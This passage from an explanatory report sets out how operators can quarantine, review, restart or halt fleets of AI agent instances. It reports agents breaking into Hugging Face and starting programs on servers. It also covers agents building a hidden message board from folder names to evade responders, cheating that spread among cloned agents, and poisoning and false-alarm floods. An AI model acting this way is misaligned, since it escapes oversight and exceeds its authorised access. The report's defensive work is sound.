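Internal records don't help an outside victim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the attack traffic offered no standard way to identify OpenAI or ask it to intervene. The paper proposes a protocol in which a victim submits what it observed and the responsible company traces it to a particular run. The protocol would not require agents to announce their operators all the time.

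### Quarantine, step by step

The steps below combine the agencies' advice with OpenAI's response in July, which dealt with whole test runs. Neither document gives the full order of steps for a single instance.

1. Pause the instance and every program it has started. The software around the model should freeze the instance, because shutting it down may erase its state. Pausing only the agent can leave its programs running. OpenAI's responders had to shut down six groups of programs that agents had started on its servers.
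2. Revoke its credentials, including any that it has created or copied. A frozen instance can't use a key, but a peer or an outsider with a copy can.
3. Cut its access to the network and to shared storage, and block others from reading the files it wrote there. Otherwise, a program that the operator overlooked can still send data out, and healthy instances can still pick up the bad material. OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes.
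4. Preserve its state. This includes its context, memory, files and tool results, and the versions of the model and prompt it used. Without them, the operator may never learn whether the instance was compromised or had drifted, and won't know what text to look for in other instances.
5. Trace which instances read its output and which ones it started. If the operator skips this, a peer that has adopted the bad behaviour can restart the outbreak.
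6. Check those peers, and block their irreversible actions until the check is complete. Quarantining all of them without a check would stop many healthy instances.
7. Start a replacement from a clean context, with the original task and new credentials. A replacement that inherits the old conversation or a poisoned memory may repeat the fault.
8. Return the replacement to full service gradually. If it gets all its permissions back at once, the operator may discover that the repair was incomplete only after further damage.

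Preserving evidence proved useful in July. OpenAI had copied files from an outside service before removing them, and those copies linked its investigation to Hugging Face's.

Tracing can involve many instances. Suppose 12 instances read a bad instance's note, and a different five instances read the work of each of the 12. Checking them all would take 72 checks. But if the operator checks the 12 direct readers first and finds that only five have adopted the bad behaviour, it then needs to check only the 25 instances that read the work of those five, for a total of 37 checks.

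Isolating and restoring instances depends on good records. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of ways to separate the parts of an agent system, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that a failure is hard to contain without knowing which agent, message and step caused it. They add that shared memory makes it much harder to return a group of agents to an earlier state.

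A clean replacement doesn't undo what the old instance did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure" that could void an agent's actions, such as mistaken payments. An operator can restore its own files from a backup, but it needs the bank's cooperation to reverse a payment, and nobody can undo the leak of a password.

The length of the trial period depends on how often the fault appeared. If a bad instance misbehaved about once every eight hours, a replacement with the same fault would still have a 37 percent chance of behaving well for eight hours, but only a 5 percent chance of doing so for 24. An operator can get the same evidence as a 24-hour trial in one hour by running 24 copies of the replacement on test work, unless the fault appears only in long sessions.

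OpenAI decides separately for each kind of work whether its models may resume, and sets conditions on the network, prompts, monitoring and review. After the July shutdown, it did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests to resume, a more cautious approach than its July 7 restart.

Under *Decommission*, the Australian government's standard for AI systems requires agencies that permanently retire an agent to shut down its processes and remove or reuse its data, memory, tools and logs. An agency that did this straight after an incident could destroy its own evidence, so it should first store a copy where no agent can read it.

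### Graded responses and who may trigger them

Full quarantine is only one possible response to an alert. The table shows a reasonable arrangement, based partly on the agencies' advice and OpenAI's plans.

| Response | What the instance can still do | Who or what could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict tools | Low-risk work | Software, after any one alert |
| Require approval | All its work, with a delay before risky actions | Software, after an alert or always for certain actions |
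| Suspend | Nothing, but it can resume later | A responder, or software after a severe alert |
| Terminate | Nothing, and it loses any unsaved work | A responder, or software if no responder answers |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This suits uncertain alerts because a healthy instance can keep working and the operator can restore its permissions later. But restricting tools works only if the operator knows which ones are dangerous. For example, an operator might leave a billing agent's email access in place because it seems harmless, and the agent could then send customer records to a stranger.

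Under the same guidance, people decide in advance which actions need approval, without the agent's input. Actions with moderate stakes would need approval from several agents, and those with high stakes would also need approval from a person. In a fleet of clones, at least one of the approving agents should run on a different model.

Human approval also becomes less effective if people have to give it too often. NIST compares this with an attack on login systems in which a criminal sends a user repeated login requests until the user approves one without thinking. Agents that constantly ask for permission could similarly train people to click "allow". One remedy the post mentions is to have a person approve a plan for the whole task. The software can then let the agent follow the plan and stop it if it departs from it.

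A report from one instance about another could trigger a check but should not be enough to suspend the reported instance. Otherwise, a single compromised instance could shut down a large part of the fleet by filing false reports.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors now feed a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

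The rule would probably have stopped the test on June 27. Responders knew the alert was real but judged that the test didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, that judgement would not be enough to keep it running.

If the notification and the review each took 30 minutes, an hour could still pass between the activity and the pause. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a bad instance would turn 0.8 others bad in that hour on average, so the outbreak would die out. But the cheating among Google DeepMind's agents spread in less than half that time. An operator could therefore freeze an instance as soon as a severe alert arrives and use the 30-minute review to decide whether to release it.

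When it published the report, OpenAI was developing software that would automatically terminate an evaluation if paged staff didn't respond within a short period. It was also developing tools to halt all evaluations of a certain type, or all those that use a certain kind of agent. These tools are for its own research, where a mistaken pause mainly delays an experiment. A company that runs agents for hospitals or banks would have to consider how a sudden stop would affect customers.

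### The cost of quarantining healthy instances

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of healthy instances every hour in a fleet of 10,000. That makes 10 false alarms an hour, and if each takes 30 minutes to review, they occupy

10 × 0.5 = 5 reviewers

at any time. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take about 21 people working 40 hours each.

Having only five reviewers on duty would not be enough in practice, because alerts arrive irregularly and every busy hour would add to a backlog that the reviewers could never reliably clear. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary a lot, an alert would wait about 18 minutes on average with six reviewers and about 5 minutes with seven. An operator with a 30-minute rule and six reviewers would therefore often have to pause healthy instances because nobody had looked at them in time.

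The reviewers might also stop paying attention. If one instance a day goes wrong, they see about 240 false alerts for each real one. A reviewer who handles 16 alerts in an eight-hour shift would see a real alert about once in 15 shifts, and might well dismiss it out of habit.

The fleet loses little capacity if reviews are quick. About five healthy instances are in quarantine at any time, or 0.05 percent of the fleet. But if nobody reviews alerts for 16 hours overnight, about 160 are waiting by morning. Long tasks are the most likely to be interrupted. An instance that works for one hour has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly quarantined, while one that works continuously for a week has a 15 percent chance.

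The agencies advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers, but they don't estimate how many reviewers this requires. An automatic second check that cleared nine out of ten false alarms would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent and reduce the work to half of one reviewer's workload.

Operators can also set traps for misbehaving instances, and OpenAI is adding some to its research systems. For example, an operator might leave a fake password where no legitimate task would need it. An instance that tries to use the password is very likely misbehaving, so false alarms should be rare, but the trap can't catch an instance that never finds it.

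Attackers may also cause false alarms deliberately. Someone who knows what triggers a quarantine could halt the service by sending harmless messages containing suspicious phrases to thousands of instances. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises a similar question about how operators of incident reporting systems could handle a flood of spurious reports. When alerts suddenly multiply, an operator could restrict tools across the fleet and suspend only the instances that have tried to do something dangerous.

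### Restarting every instance on a schedule

An operator can also restart all instances regularly, whether or not they look healthy. Castro and Liskov's proactive recovery is based on this idea. Regular restarts need no detector, so they also work against faults that nobody has noticed.

Suppose a bad instance turns 0.8 others bad per hour, and the operator restarts each instance every *T* hours, at different times. An instance can go bad at any point between two restarts, so it stays bad for *T*/2 hours on average, and the reproduction number is

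*R* = 0.8 × *T*/2 = 0.4*T*.

Restarting instances every two and a half hours would bring *R* down to 1, and restarting them more often would make outbreaks die out, even if the operator never identified a bad instance. If each restart takes three minutes of working time, a two-hour schedule uses 2.5 percent of the fleet's time, while the detector in the previous example requires up to 21 reviewers.

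Restarting every instance at the same time would end an outbreak if the bad behaviour existed only in the instances' contexts, because no bad instance would remain to pass it on. It would also interrupt the whole service.

Like any fresh start, a scheduled restart clears only faults in an instance's context, although issuing new credentials would also make stolen ones useless. The new instance may read the same poisoned memory, shared file or malicious email again. Any fault in the system prompt or the weights remains, as does any damage the old instance has done.

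Frequent restarts also disrupt long tasks. An instance that has spent two hours understanding a customer's software has to leave notes for its replacement, or the replacement has to start again. Notes can omit an instruction, as compaction did with Summer Yue's email agent, so the operator should give every new instance the original instructions word for word.

Restarts can also hide a fault by erasing the evidence. An operator that saves each instance's state before restarting it could test a random sample of the saved states and find problems that no detector had flagged. Instances working on long tasks with valuable context could be restarted less often and monitored more closely, while each short task could begin with a new instance.

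### When to stop the whole fleet

If the same fault recurs in fresh instances that have had no contact with the bad one, the cause is probably something they share, such as the weights, the prompt or the environment. In that case, isolating individual instances won't remove the cause.

Two failures among a few fresh instances can be strong evidence of more than coincidence. If a fault normally affects one instance in 1,000 and the operator starts 20 fresh ones on the same kind of task, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.02 percent. Twenty successes are weaker evidence that there is no fault, because a fault that affects one instance in ten would go undetected 12 percent of the time.

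The operator can then look for the shared cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Likely cause if the fault disappears |
|---|---|
| Use empty memory and simulated tools | Shared memory or the environment |
| Go back to the previous system prompt | The prompt |
| Go back to the previous model | The weights |
| Use different hardware and serving software | The servers |

A fault may also have two causes that act together. The model may have a tendency to cheat that only a badly worded prompt brings out, and changing either the model or the prompt would then make the fault disappear. Testing the old prompt with the new model, and the new prompt with the old model, would show whether the fault needs both.

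These tests take time, and the fleet may be doing harm while they run. If 2 of 20 fresh instances fail, the true failure rate could be from about 1 to 32 percent, or roughly 100 to 3,200 instances in a fleet of 10,000. An operator that can't rule out serious, irreversible harm should stop the fleet first and find the cause afterwards. For a milder fault, it could withdraw one tool from every instance or go back to the previous prompt. A habit such as mentioning goblins hardly justifies interrupting everyone's work.

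An operator can return to a previous version only if it has kept that version in working order. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions for this purpose. The operator should also test the old version for the fault, because a recently discovered problem may have been there for months.

Many operators rent their model and can't change its weights, so they may have to switch to another company's model or wait for a repair. They also can't intervene in other companies' systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much common governance their agents have. A company that controls every agent in a system can stop them all. In a marketplace shared by several companies, it can stop only its own agents and depends on agreed rules for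 the rest. On the open internet, there may be no agreed rules. An operator whose bad instance has sent files to other companies' agents should therefore warn those companies as part of the quarantine.

### Is the problem the model or the environment?

Opinions differ on where an operator should focus once the immediate danger has passed. Much research on AI safety has tried to make each model behave well. In the essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that this is necessary but not sufficient, because agents that behave well individually may not do so as a group.

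In the essay's example, 100 fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats are likely to turn back next time. Bariach and Law want developers to invest as seriously in the rules and incentives that agents work under as in the agents themselves.

Their main concern is agents with different makers and values, but something similar can happen among clones. Google DeepMind counted only the first accepted proof of each problem, which gave its agents a reason to cheat even though they all had the same weights. Letting several agents earn credit for the same problem would have removed that incentive without changing the model.

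Jing and colleagues also emphasise the environment, for a different reason. They argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often have the same cause, a system's failure to keep instructions, data and actions apart. Software can enforce this separation whatever the model does, whereas a written instruction works only if the model follows it.

An operator has to find every route through the environment, while the agents need only one. OpenAI's agents built a new message board in the rebuilt store by using folder names as messages, which the responders had not anticipated. A model less inclined to look for such routes would have been safer in the same store. The model also mattered in Vaid's experiments, where Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat that most copies of GPT-5.6 Luna adopted under the same conditions.

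OpenAI is putting high-risk agents in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure does not let an agent out. It is also training its models to avoid unauthorised access and to be harder to mislead through messages from unverified sources. It is setting thresholds for when bad behaviour during training should lead to an immediate response.

For a fleet of clones, changing the environment seems a better first response than retraining, because an operator can close a shared folder in minutes without knowing which instances are bad. Retraining takes much longer, and any new fault it introduces reaches every instance. But if agents keep finding new routes after the operator closes the old ones, as they did in July, the operator should stop using that model until its developer has changed it.
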